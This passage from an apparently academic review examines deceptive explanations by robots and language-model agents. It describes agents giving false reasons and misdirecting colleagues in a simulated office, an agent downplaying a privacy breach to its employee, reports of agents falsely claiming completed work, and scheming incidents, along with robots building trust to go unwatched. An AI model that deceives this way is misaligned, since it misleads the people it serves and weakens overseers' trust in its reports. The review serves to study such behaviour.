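A policy of telling white lies does more harm than good, even though a single lie may be beneficial on balance. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite, calls this cumulative harm. Placebos work because patients trust doctors, but if everyone knows that doctors prescribe placebos, patients trust them less and the placebos stop working. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that this "does not bode well" for the greater-good argument, since people will deal with most machines over a long period.

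Sakai and Nagai (2021) suggest in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that robots' explanations can change people's minds because people commonly believe that robots don't lie and that what robots know is correct. If a robot told only lies, its explanations would be meaningless.

They also compare two untruths. In one, a robot solves a maths problem with a complicated formula but explains the answer using a diagram. This seems harmless, and it resembles the invented but true explanation that most people in the rescue survey accepted. In the other, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one, and says that the old cup was dirty or that today is the owner's birthday. Sakai and Nagai expect that most people would be furious if they found out. The birthday lie might please the owner at first, but it also hides the robot's mistake. Someone who catches a robot in such a lie has reason to wonder whether it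 is also hiding something with its other kind explanations.

Lying can add many more messages than it saves if the supervisor finds out. Suppose a robot gives 100 explanations and lies in ten of them, saving one message each time. If the supervisor discovers a lie and asks for confirmation of each of the next 100 explanations, the lies will have saved ten messages and added 100. They also make the supervisor doubt the explanations that were true.

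This objection is weaker when people meet a robot only once, as survivors of an earthquake might. It is also weaker if people forgive the lie when they learn the reason for it, though experiments are needed to show how they react to being misled. But thousands of robots may run the same software, so people who hear that one of them lied during a rescue have grounds to doubt them all.

### Agreeing in advance to be deceived

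Many of these objections would be much weaker if people had agreed to the lies beforehand. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask, without answering, whether someone can consent to being deceived for the greater good, what such a user agreement would look like, and how the law would respond when things went wrong.

Consent of this kind has good precedents. People who join a placebo-controlled drug trial agree that they may unknowingly receive a dummy pill, and poker players accept that others will bluff. A supervisor could likewise choose to trade some accuracy for speed by agreeing before a mission that the robot may simplify its explanations, even falsely, while radio time is short. A careful agreement would rule out lies about hazards or about which areas the team has searched. It would also require the robot to correct every falsehood afterwards and let the supervisor withdraw at any time.

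But the agreement changes how the supervisor understands what the robot says. Someone who has agreed to white lies about routes will hear "There is no door D" as "Don't bother with the routes through door D". If that is all the robot means, it isn't really lying, because it doesn't intend the supervisor to believe the literal words. It could instead say, "The routes through door D are worse. Details later." That is true, about as short, and doesn't give anyone a false belief about the door. Under the agreement, a real lie is useful only if the supervisor forgets the agreement or doesn't expect it to apply.

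Drug trials avoid this problem because participants don't make decisions based on which pill they received, and the researchers keep a record of who got what. A supervisor has to keep making decisions during the rescue. Other people may also rely on what the robot said. If the supervisor tells a second crew that there is no door D, that crew will plan around a lie it never agreed to hear.

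## Experiments on people who receive misleading explanations

Experiments can show whether people believe a false explanation told to them, whereas surveys about lying robots record what people think of lies told to someone else. Most of these experiments use news headlines, quiz questions or conspiracy theories, because researchers can check the answers and recruit many people online. Experiments with robots and plans are fewer and smaller.

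### False verdicts and false reasons

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system's false claims are more convincing when they come with an explanation. They recruited 1,192 Americans online and showed each one 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated how true each statement seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE". The other group also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose it to suit the results.

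A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The reason therefore added more than 40% to the verdict's effect, but most of the combined effect came from the verdict. If the same holds for plans, a robot could win much agreement just by saying "C is the best route", without giving a reason.

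Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They had not registered this comparison in advance. The result doesn't show that people find false reasons better than true ones, because the study measured how far people's ratings moved in either direction. If someone already thinks a true headline is probably true, their rating can rise only a little when the AI confirms it but can fall much further when the AI denies it.

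The trivia results need more caution than the headline results because at least one trivia item is mislabelled. A printed example marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

The experiment also varied whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the explanation, if true, would guarantee the verdict. If the black box is bright orange, it can't be black, so that explanation is valid. For a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3 wrote that the organisation had announced a bus tour. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that the headline was. Invalid explanations left people believing false headlines 0.35 points less than valid ones did, and had no clear effect on belief in true headlines. (One sentence in the paper has belief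 in false headlines increasing, but the negative coefficient and the paper's conclusion both indicate a decrease.)

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This would not help a supervisor who hears the lie "There is no door D", because the argument for route C is valid even though its premise is false.

Other personal qualities also gave little protection. People who did well on a short test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no better at resisting false verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by a false verdict alone, but adding a reason didn't increase this difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. This last result was one of many the researchers tested, and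 it relies on people's own estimates of their knowledge.

### Whether permission to lie makes a model more persuasive

The GPT-3 explanations were a sentence or two long, and participants couldn't reply to them. Newer models can hold a conversation and answer objections. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such conversations with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

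The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In two of them, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI system with access to the web then checked the model's claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
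|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, could invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, could invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, had to be truthful | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Requiring the model to tell the truth made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Part of this drop occurred because, in about 15% of conversations, the truthful model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. When the truthful model did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard model, which could lie.

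Costello and colleagues call all results from the third experiment exploratory because they did not preregister it separately. They also recruited the three groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to a lying or a truthful model. The third group was about eleven years younger on average, although age didn't predict how easily people changed their minds.

The results for arguing against the theories are more relevant to white lies. About 91% of the theories were false, so a model arguing against them was usually defending a correct conclusion, like a robot whose route really is the best. Here the truthful model was about as persuasive as the two that could lie. The standard model rarely used its freedom to lie, since only 4.5% of its claims against the theories were false. But the model without safeguards made false claims 11.8% of the time and was still no more persuasive. This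 suggests that an agent with a good plan loses little by telling the truth, at least when it has time to give its reasons.

A model can also mislead people without lying. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of Costello and colleagues' experiments, the model still raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. It supported a false conclusion by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a form of selective explanation that the researchers call paltering. A rule that checks each statement separately would miss most of it.

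The fourth experiment tested four leading models of the time, all with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. Claude raised belief the most even though a smaller share of its claims for the theories were false, about 41% compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

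In related research on persuasion, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, because the same techniques also affected how much information the models gave and how they structured their arguments. A model that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong.

In the first experiment, participants trusted AI more after GPT-4o misled them. Their trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after conversations arguing against one. They also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative. Participants gave these ratings before learning that the model might have lied to them, so the ratings only measure how people respond to a deception they haven't discovered.

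Corrections worked well. After the ratings, participants read that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI that could see the whole conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. A supervisor would rarely get such thorough help. They might discover that door D exists without learning what else the robot had made up, and they might already have sent someone the wrong way.

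### When people resist false answers

People may resist misleading explanations more when they have something to lose. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers. In the main experiment, a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued in a live chat for either the right or the wrong answer to each of ten two-choice questions. The 1,242 participants included 354 persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

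Quiz takers had money at stake and had been warned that their partner might not be helpful. They chose the answer Claude recommended 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Some people would have chosen those answers anyway, so the figures overstate the effect of persuasion.

Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, while human persuaders' influence didn't. Each quiz taker received both good and bad advice, so they may have learned to discount what Claude told them, including its good advice.

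People also find it harder to resist a false explanation when they can't judge the answer for themselves. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. In 30 of the 40, the AI defended a wrong answer. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

In the roughly 65% of cases where people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average trust ratings of 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The difficulty of the question mattered even more. On easy questions, wrong answers averaged 3.69 and right ones 4.98, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

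Participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations more than right ones in medicine and business, but much less than right ones in mathematics, history and law. Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone were among the most effective. Flattery and sympathy mostly worked less well.

Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Fan and colleagues also found that trust fell steeply after a run of "detected" attacks. But they counted any rating of 3 or below as a detection, so a person who distrusts everything would appear to have detected one attack after another. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people learn from catching a lie.

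### An early experiment with law students

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built false explanations from a simplified copy of a program's behaviour. They wrote the program, which predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which the law students in the study had said such a program should never use, and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, which they had said it should consider.

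Lakkaraju and Bastani then produced simple sets of rules that gave the same prediction as the program about 97–99% of the time. They could leave out race and gender because other facts about a defendant, such as where they live, can stand in for them. Each of 41 law students saw either the program itself or one set of rules, and answered whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it. The shares who said yes were:

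- 9.1% of those who saw the program itself
- 10% of those who saw rules that included race and gender along with the two facts they wanted
- 70% of those who saw rules with none of these four facts
- 88% of those who saw rules with the two facts they wanted and without race or gender

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the top two and the bottom two is unlikely to be due to chance. The students knew the subject and had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In another test, six students could ask for different explanations of the same program, such as how it treated people of different races, and only one trusted the program.

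The misleading rules are unfaithful explanations because they predict what the program does but don't describe how it decides. Measuring their accuracy couldn't reveal this, much as the completeness test can't reveal a lie about door D.

### Trust that a false explanation could exploit

A supervisor usually deals with the same robot many times, and the trust the robot has already earned makes a false explanation more believable. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) designed a robot that considers this trust when choosing a plan. Early on, it follows the plan its supervisor expects, even if that plan is less efficient. Once the supervisor trusts it enough to stop watching closely, it switches to the more efficient plan that would have surprised them.

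Their model divides trust into levels. Let ω(i) be the probability that a supervisor at level i watches the robot, and p the probability that someone who sees a given unexpected plan keeps the same level of trust. After an unexpected plan, and below the highest level, the supervisor's trust:

- rises one level with probability 1 − ω(i)
- stays the same with probability ω(i) × p
- falls one level with probability ω(i) × (1 − p)

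Trust can rise after an unexpected plan because a supervisor who didn't watch sees only that the robot reached its goal. A plan that the supervisor considers optimal always raises trust by one level, up to the maximum.

Zahedi and colleagues tested the idea on 79 people, nearly all students, who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or earn 100 points by labelling images. They gained 100 points if the robot succeeded, lost 200 if it failed, and got 50 if they were watching and stopped it. After each round, they filled in a short trust questionnaire, scored from 0 to 1. The analysis left out people who had watched three rounds or fewer.

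By the last round, average trust was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for one that chose at random between the plan people expected and a lower-cost plan, and 0.39 for one that always chose the lower-cost plan. The trust-aware robot's total cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always did what people expected. Nearly all of that difference came from one of the four tasks, in which the expected plan had a cost of 500 and the lower-cost plan 19, so a typical difference would be much smaller.

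The experiment also showed that people watched the robot less as their trust in it grew. Based on the groups with the other three robots, the researchers estimated that people watched 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels, and 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at the next three. At the highest level, a robot would therefore be unobserved in about three rounds out of four.

None of the robots lied, and their surprising plans were good ones. But a robot with a worse plan could build up trust in the same way and then exploit that trust. False explanations would make this easier. In the model, a plan counts as expected if it looks optimal after the robot has explained it, and the rule for updating trust doesn't depend on whether the explanation was true. The false claim "There is no door D" would raise trust by a level, just as an honest report of the rubble would. The supervisor wouldn't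 discover the lie by watching the robot, because they would see it enter the pump room as it had said it would, but would never see the door.

Explanations can also restore trust after a robot has let someone down. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help and came back 30 seconds later. Half the players saw the message "I'm busy", while the others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate the building first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

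The explanation made little difference at first. Trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 among players who read only "I'm busy" and from 8.0 to 4.7 among those who received the explanation. By the end, trust had recovered to 6.2 in the first group and 7.9 in the second.

The longer message was true, but the players could not know that because the evacuation took place out of their sight. An idle robot could have sent the same message without being caught. The recovery therefore shows the effect of a believable excuse, whether or not it is true. Some of the difference may also have come from tone, since "I'm busy" is curt. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and 5.8 with it.

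### From headlines to plans

The sizes of the effects on headlines and conspiracy theories do not reliably predict the effects of misleading explanations of plans. Standard GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words in each conversation, with around a dozen claims specific enough to check, while the lie about door D is one short sentence. Costello and colleagues also chose people who were unsure what to believe, whereas a supervisor has a map that shows the door.

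The map should help the supervisor as prior knowledge helped people in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. But the supervisor also knows that the building is damaged and the map may be out of date. When the robot says the map is wrong, the supervisor therefore has a reason to discard the evidence that contradicts the robot. People judging a headline seldom have such a good reason to doubt what they know.

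Choosing the best route through a large building is also more like a hard exam question than an easy one, and Fan and colleagues found that people trusted wrong answers more when the questions were hard.

However, people may be more careful about acting on a belief than reporting it. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Claude and Grok greatly increased belief in the theories, but the share of people who would post in support of them rose by less than nine percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. A supervisor might similarly believe the robot but hesitate to send a second crew because of what it said. Or they might approve the plan quickly because they are busy and the robot is waiting. Approving a robot's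 route is also part of the supervisor's job, unlike posting about a conspiracy theory, which can damage a person's reputation.

The study of the bail program fits a different planning problem, in which the agent has a hidden goal. The law students used an account of how a system worked to decide whether to rely on it in future. A supervisor is in much the same position if told that a robot chooses routes by cost when it actually follows an operator's instruction to visit the pump room.

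### The experiment that is missing

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people received a false model-reconciliation explanation of a plan and researchers measured whether they accepted it, whether they found out it was false, and how much they trusted the agent afterwards. The closest experiment is the map game with 27 participants, in which Chakraborti and colleagues tested only honest explanations. Participants mostly judged the plan correctly even when an explanation didn't show that it was optimal, which suggests that people can notice when an explanation is incomplete. A false explanation that passes the completeness test doesn't have this flaw.

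Researchers could extend the map game to test false explanations. Participants would supervise a robot for ten or more rounds and earn points for approving good routes and rejecting bad ones. Each would work with one of five robots:

- one that gives a true explanation covering every fact that could make its route look wrong later
- one that gives the shortest true explanation and leaves out a hazard
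- one that tells a white lie to justify the best route
- one that tells the same lie to justify a worse route
- one that says the same false thing because its camera is faulty

The explanations should be about equally long, so that people don't prefer the lie just because it is shorter. After approving a route, participants would direct a colleague through the same building, to measure how much a false or missing fact harms their next decision. In some rounds, they would then receive a photograph showing door D or the hazard. The researchers would record who noticed that the photograph conflicted with what the robot had said.

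For the remaining rounds, every robot would tell the truth. Participants could give up points to check its statements, as those in the trust-aware study did to watch the robot. Their checks, approvals and trust scores would show how much the discovery had damaged trust and for how long. Comparing the robot that had lied with the one that had a faulty camera would show whether people react to the deception or only to the error. Telling half the participants why the robot had lied would test whether a good motive reduces the damage.

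Such an experiment would need many more people than the existing studies of robots and plans. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 70% to 55% between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 160 people per group, or 800 for all five. They would also have to get consent. Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that some of the information might be inaccurate, and a similar notice could make people more suspicious of the robot than a real supervisor would be.

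## False reasons given by language-model agents

In most of these experiments, researchers told a machine to mislead people or wrote the misleading explanation themselves. This fits Chakraborti and Kambhampati's 2019 view that someone has to program an agent to deceive. But they were writing about planners, which have an explicit planning model and normally a restriction on edits.

A language model is a program that learns to continue text, and an agent built on one can also use tools such as a calendar or a messaging service. The agent produces "There is no door D" in the same way as "There is rubble behind door D", and no built-in step compares either sentence with a planning model. A designer therefore does not need to remove a restriction for the agent to give a false reason.

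False statements by language-model agents are also harder to identify, because these agents have no planning model for a statement to contradict. *Trilemma* instead checks each statement against the messages, calendars and other records that the agent had read before making it.

### A simulated office

The agents in *Trilemma* represent employees of a fictional company, who have to divide two tasks among themselves on the messaging service Slack. One task, a new search feature, needs a data scientist and an engineer. The other, a review of the company's testing platform, needs a data scientist and a product manager. Bob is the team's only engineer and Dan its only product manager, so either Alice or Carol, the two data scientists, has to work with Bob.

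Both women have told friends in private messages that they refuse to work with him because of repeated harassment and sexist comments, and asked them not to pass this on. Both have also written that they are well prepared for the search task but badly prepared for the review.

Alice tells her agent only to handle the staffing without waiting for her approval. The agent learns about Bob from her messages, but a standing instruction forbids it to reveal or hint at anything she has shared privately. Dan's agent chairs the discussion and asks anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle". If Alice's agent tries to keep her away from Bob, it can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the private one, or refuse to give a reason. It can also give in and let her work with him.

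The researchers define a false claim as a concrete statement that contradicts something the agent has already read, and that the agent uses to get the outcome it wants or deflect the question. For example, one agent wrote that the review was "where I'm useful from day one", although Alice had called herself "substantially underprepared" for it. Misdirection replaces the real reason with another one, using only true statements. Another agent wrote that Alice had already done two similar search projects and would rather work in depth on the testing platform. She had done the two projects, but they weren't why the agent was asking for the review.

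Neither definition requires intent to deceive, because the researchers found it hard to establish what an agent believed or intended at a given moment.

### What the agents said

The main experiment used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model controlled all the agents in ten runs, which gave 140 agents representing Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of them gave false or misleading reasons. Forty-one made false claims and another 66 misdirected. The other 28 did neither, and most of them declined to explain. One agent posted nothing and told Carol that it wouldn't "invent a fake justification".

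Eight of the 41 agents that made false claims invented an event or a record. Most of the others drew a conclusion from their employee's real work that her messages contradicted. A rule against inventing events or records would therefore have applied to only 8 of the 107.

The false and misleading reasons seldom led to agreement. Alice's and Carol's agents usually both claimed the review and refused to give way, and only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid division of the work.

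The researchers also varied the instruction about confidentiality, with 140 agents at each level:

| Instruction | Revealed the private reason | Made a false claim | Misdirected | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Don't reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong, specific ban | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

Some agents both revealed the private reason and misled people, so they appear in more than one column. The instructions protected the secret about Bob, but the share of agents that avoided deception fell by almost half. The 2019 claim therefore doesn't carry over to these agents, because deception can be a side effect of a reasonable privacy rule even when the designer hasn't asked for lies.

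Even without a confidentiality instruction, well over half the agents gave a false or misleading reason. However, the researchers had made honesty harder by telling the agents not to pass the decision to someone else and by removing from the team the only other data scientist who could have taken the job. The agents also had a motive many people would approve of, which was to protect a colleague from someone who had harassed her. In the text they produced before posting, some agents described their own statements as white lies.

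Some agents also misled the person they worked for. The researchers read the reasoning of 38 agents that had revealed private information, and about five of them played down the disclosure when reporting back. One told the employee it worked for "private reason protected" after posting a sentence that it had itself described as arguably revealing her dislike of Bob.

### A ready-made excuse

Models handled the conflict differently. Every agent running on Kimi K3 gave a false or misleading reason. The researchers also tested two closed models, which aren't available for download. Of the 20 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 4 made false claims and 11 misdirected. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 made false claims, 7 misdirected and 11 did neither, though its agents revealed the private reason more often.

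A second experiment changed the ranking. This time a colleague called George asks Alice for an hour at 4 pm. Bob then proposes 4 pm, his only free hour, for the first meeting about the search task. Alice's agent can accept George's request and then cite it as the reason she can't work with Bob.

GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 8 of 10 runs, and in one message called the appointment a commitment that "cannot move". Kimi K3 did it in only 2. A model that rarely constructs a misleading reason may still use one that is already available. The stricter confidentiality instruction in this experiment may explain part of the change.

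The researchers then repeated the experiment without Alice's wish to avoid Bob. In 58 of 62 runs, her agent asked George to move the appointment or declined his time, and Alice ended up working with Bob in all 62. The agents treated the same appointment as fixed when it kept Alice away from Bob and as movable when it didn't. This is good evidence that the appointment wasn't the real reason, and it doesn't depend on interpreting what the agents were thinking.

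Claude Opus 5 used the excuse in four runs but withdrew it each time. In one run, it wrote that the appointment could be moved and was not the obstacle, but it still refused the task.

### Telling an agent never to lie

Telling the agent to be honest is an obvious remedy. The researchers tested this with 100 agents on five models by adding two sentences to the strictest version of the confidentiality instruction. These told each agent never to lie on its employee's behalf and that everything it posted went out as the employee's own word.

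Adding the sentences made almost no difference. The number of agents making false claims fell from 30 to 28, and the number misdirecting rose from 34 to 38, both within the range of chance. The added sentences didn't say what to do when honesty and confidentiality conflicted, although the agents could still decline to give a reason.

The difference was in the models' reasoning traces, the text they wrote before posting. Without the honesty instruction, the traces of 21 of the 30 agents acknowledged that the claim was false or that the agent couldn't verify it. With the instruction, only 12 of 28 did. The researchers suggest that the instruction made agents omit the doubt rather than become honest. The numbers are small, but they give designers reason to be careful, because someone who read only the traces might conclude that the instruction had worked.

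The agents may also have understood "lie" narrowly. The researchers examined the traces of 14 runs in which open-weight models had used George's appointment as an excuse. In all 14, the agent named Bob as the real reason, and in 13 it treated inventing a reason as dishonest but choosing a true, misleading one as acceptable. An instruction that forbade substitute reasons and told the agent to say "I can't discuss my reason" would make such excuses harder to justify.

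### How much weight the numbers can bear

A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did most of the labelling. It read everything an agent had seen and posted, but not the reasoning trace, and gave the agent a single label. If the label was false claim or misdirection, the model then read the trace up to the message in question to check whether the agent had acknowledged the problem. It did all this three times, and the majority result was used. People reviewed every case given either label in the end, which should have removed many false alarms, but the researchers accept that they probably missed some deception.

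An agent counted as misleading if it sent even one misleading message, however many honest ones it sent. The 107 agents labelled this way were 79% of those that wanted to avoid Bob, but this doesn't mean that 79% of their messages were misleading. Some of the false claims were also matters of degree, since how well someone fits a task is partly an opinion and people who want an assignment often oversell themselves.

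All the figures come from one invented office, and the two agents in each run influenced each other, so the results don't amount to 135 independent trials. Some models also suspected they were being tested, though the researchers found that this didn't suppress deception. They don't claim the same rates would appear elsewhere. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that language-model agents can give false reasons without being told to.

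### Choosing true facts to suit a listener

In misdirection, an agent misleads by choosing which truths to tell, and in model reconciliation it needs an estimate of the listener's beliefs to choose well. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can choose facts this way. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to influence which of three proposals a listener chooses. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems or the speed of their development, giving nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and can't state anything false.

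In MindGames, the listener lacks four of the facts. Two would make the persuader's preferred proposal look best, but the other two would make a different one look better still. The persuader therefore has to reveal the first two and withhold the others. This is worse for the listener than a minimally complete explanation (MCE), because a fully informed listener would reject the persuader's proposal, whereas the supervisor in the pool example still accepts route C after learning everything.

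Someone who reveals facts at random rarely wins. If they make n disclosures, possibly repeating themselves, the chance of success is:

- P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither harmful fact. The part in square brackets is the chance of revealing both helpful facts, given that neither harmful one was revealed. The result is highest at six disclosures, at about 7.5%.

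The listener was a simple program that accepted whatever the persuader said as true, answered questions about its knowledge and preferences, and gave no other information. When the persuader could see the listener's knowledge and preferences from the start, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to ask for this information, people won 29% and o1-preview did no better than chance. Moore and colleagues concluded that language models plan well when they have information about what a listener thinks, but are poor at getting it.

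A year later, Moore, Cooper and colleagues repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and added human listeners (*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, 2026). Some listeners played a role with preferences the researchers had assigned, while others used their own.

| Listener | Persuader | Success when the listener's mind was hidden | Success when it was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
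| Simple program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Simple program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

With human listeners, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders even when it couldn't see what the listener thought, although its lead in those conditions was not statistically significant. It had not become better at finding out what listeners thought, and asked less than one question for every two role-playing games with hidden information. Moore and colleagues calculated that if the simple program had responded to the same disclosures, o3 would have won only 2% of those games. They concluded that a model can persuade people without working out what they believe, for instance through rhetoric or by supplying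 a lot of information.

Persuasion didn't necessarily harm the listeners. In the role-playing games, people almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, and in 19% of games they made a better one. Some games had a proposal that suited both sides, and people were more willing than the program to accept it.

The results for people with their own preferences are the least certain. Each condition had between 18 and 57 games left after the researchers excluded more than half of all games because the listener's first choice didn't match the preferences the listener had given in a survey. Both models are also far behind current ones, so o3's 6% is weak evidence of what an agent could do today.

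When an agent uses model reconciliation to mislead a supervisor about a plan, the explanation can fail if the agent misjudges what the supervisor believes. The second study suggests that this safeguard might not work against a language-model agent, which could persuade the supervisor without estimating those beliefs.

### Reports from people who use agents

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities to study how agents fail in ordinary use. They used a language model to pick out posts that described an agent departing from what its user expected. It found 6,623 such failures, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. In a related kind of failure, an agent said that it couldn't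 send email although it had a connection to Gmail.

The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks people in these communities gave to agents without posting about them. Most of the largest communities were about programming, where a user can open a file and see whether it has changed.

Mittal and colleagues also showed that complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is. They described kinds of failure to 73 experienced users and asked which ones the users had encountered. The ranking of failures by number of complaints had almost no relation to the ranking by how commonly users had encountered them, with a correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement. For example, excessive flattery or apology accounted for only 1.3% of complaints, but 13 of the 16 users asked about it had encountered it.

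False reports may be especially easy to undercount because people can complain only about the ones they discover. The participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they rated false reports of work as both serious and hard to spot.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for more alarming behaviour on the social network X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want. They used language models to filter and score 3.4 million posts with screenshots or links to conversations, and identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In one example they give, a user wrote in a caption that Anthropic's Opus had lied to Google's Gemini because Gemini was refusing to transcribe a video.

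The 698 incidents include cases where agents openly ignored instructions rather than lied, since Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat this as related to scheming. About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5 out of 9, the lowest score that counted, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Screenshots can be faked, and the researchers could only reduce this risk by marking down implausible posts.

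Incidents rose nearly fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold. This suggests that the increase wasn't just due to more discussion. But people may also have been using agents much more, or giving them more freedom to act. To find out whether agents had become more deceptive, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out each month.

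Neither collection can reliably show whether an agent meant to deceive. An agent may report that it has updated a file because the update failed without an error message, because it lost track of a long task, or because claiming success was a way to finish. The user sees the same false statement in all three cases. In the simulated office, the researchers could compare each statement with everything the agent had read, but a screenshot seldom includes all of that.

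### Whether a reasoning trace is an explanation

Some of the evidence about the office agents comes from their reasoning traces. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to treat such traces as the faithful explanations that the agents' public statements do not provide. Kambhampati also helped to develop model reconciliation.

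One argument starts from how developers train language models to write a reasoning trace before an answer. A separate program checks the answer, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. Typically nothing rewards the trace for being correct, so a model can learn to write traces that help it reach good answers without describing how it reached them.

To test this on traces they could check, the researchers trained models on mazes together with the steps that A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes, took to solve them. A* follows exact rules, so a program could verify whether the steps a model wrote were valid and led to its answer. Whether the steps were valid was only loosely related to whether the route was correct.

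The researchers then trained models on swapped traces, so that each maze came with the steps for solving a different one. These models found correct routes as well as the earlier models, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. This suggests that the models benefited from consistent patterns in the traces, whether or not the steps made sense.

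The same group found something similar to its maze result when it trained ordinary language models to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces. In another of the group's studies, showing people a trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept wrong answers. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should decide whether to trust an answer by checking it, and should stop looking to the trace for reasons.

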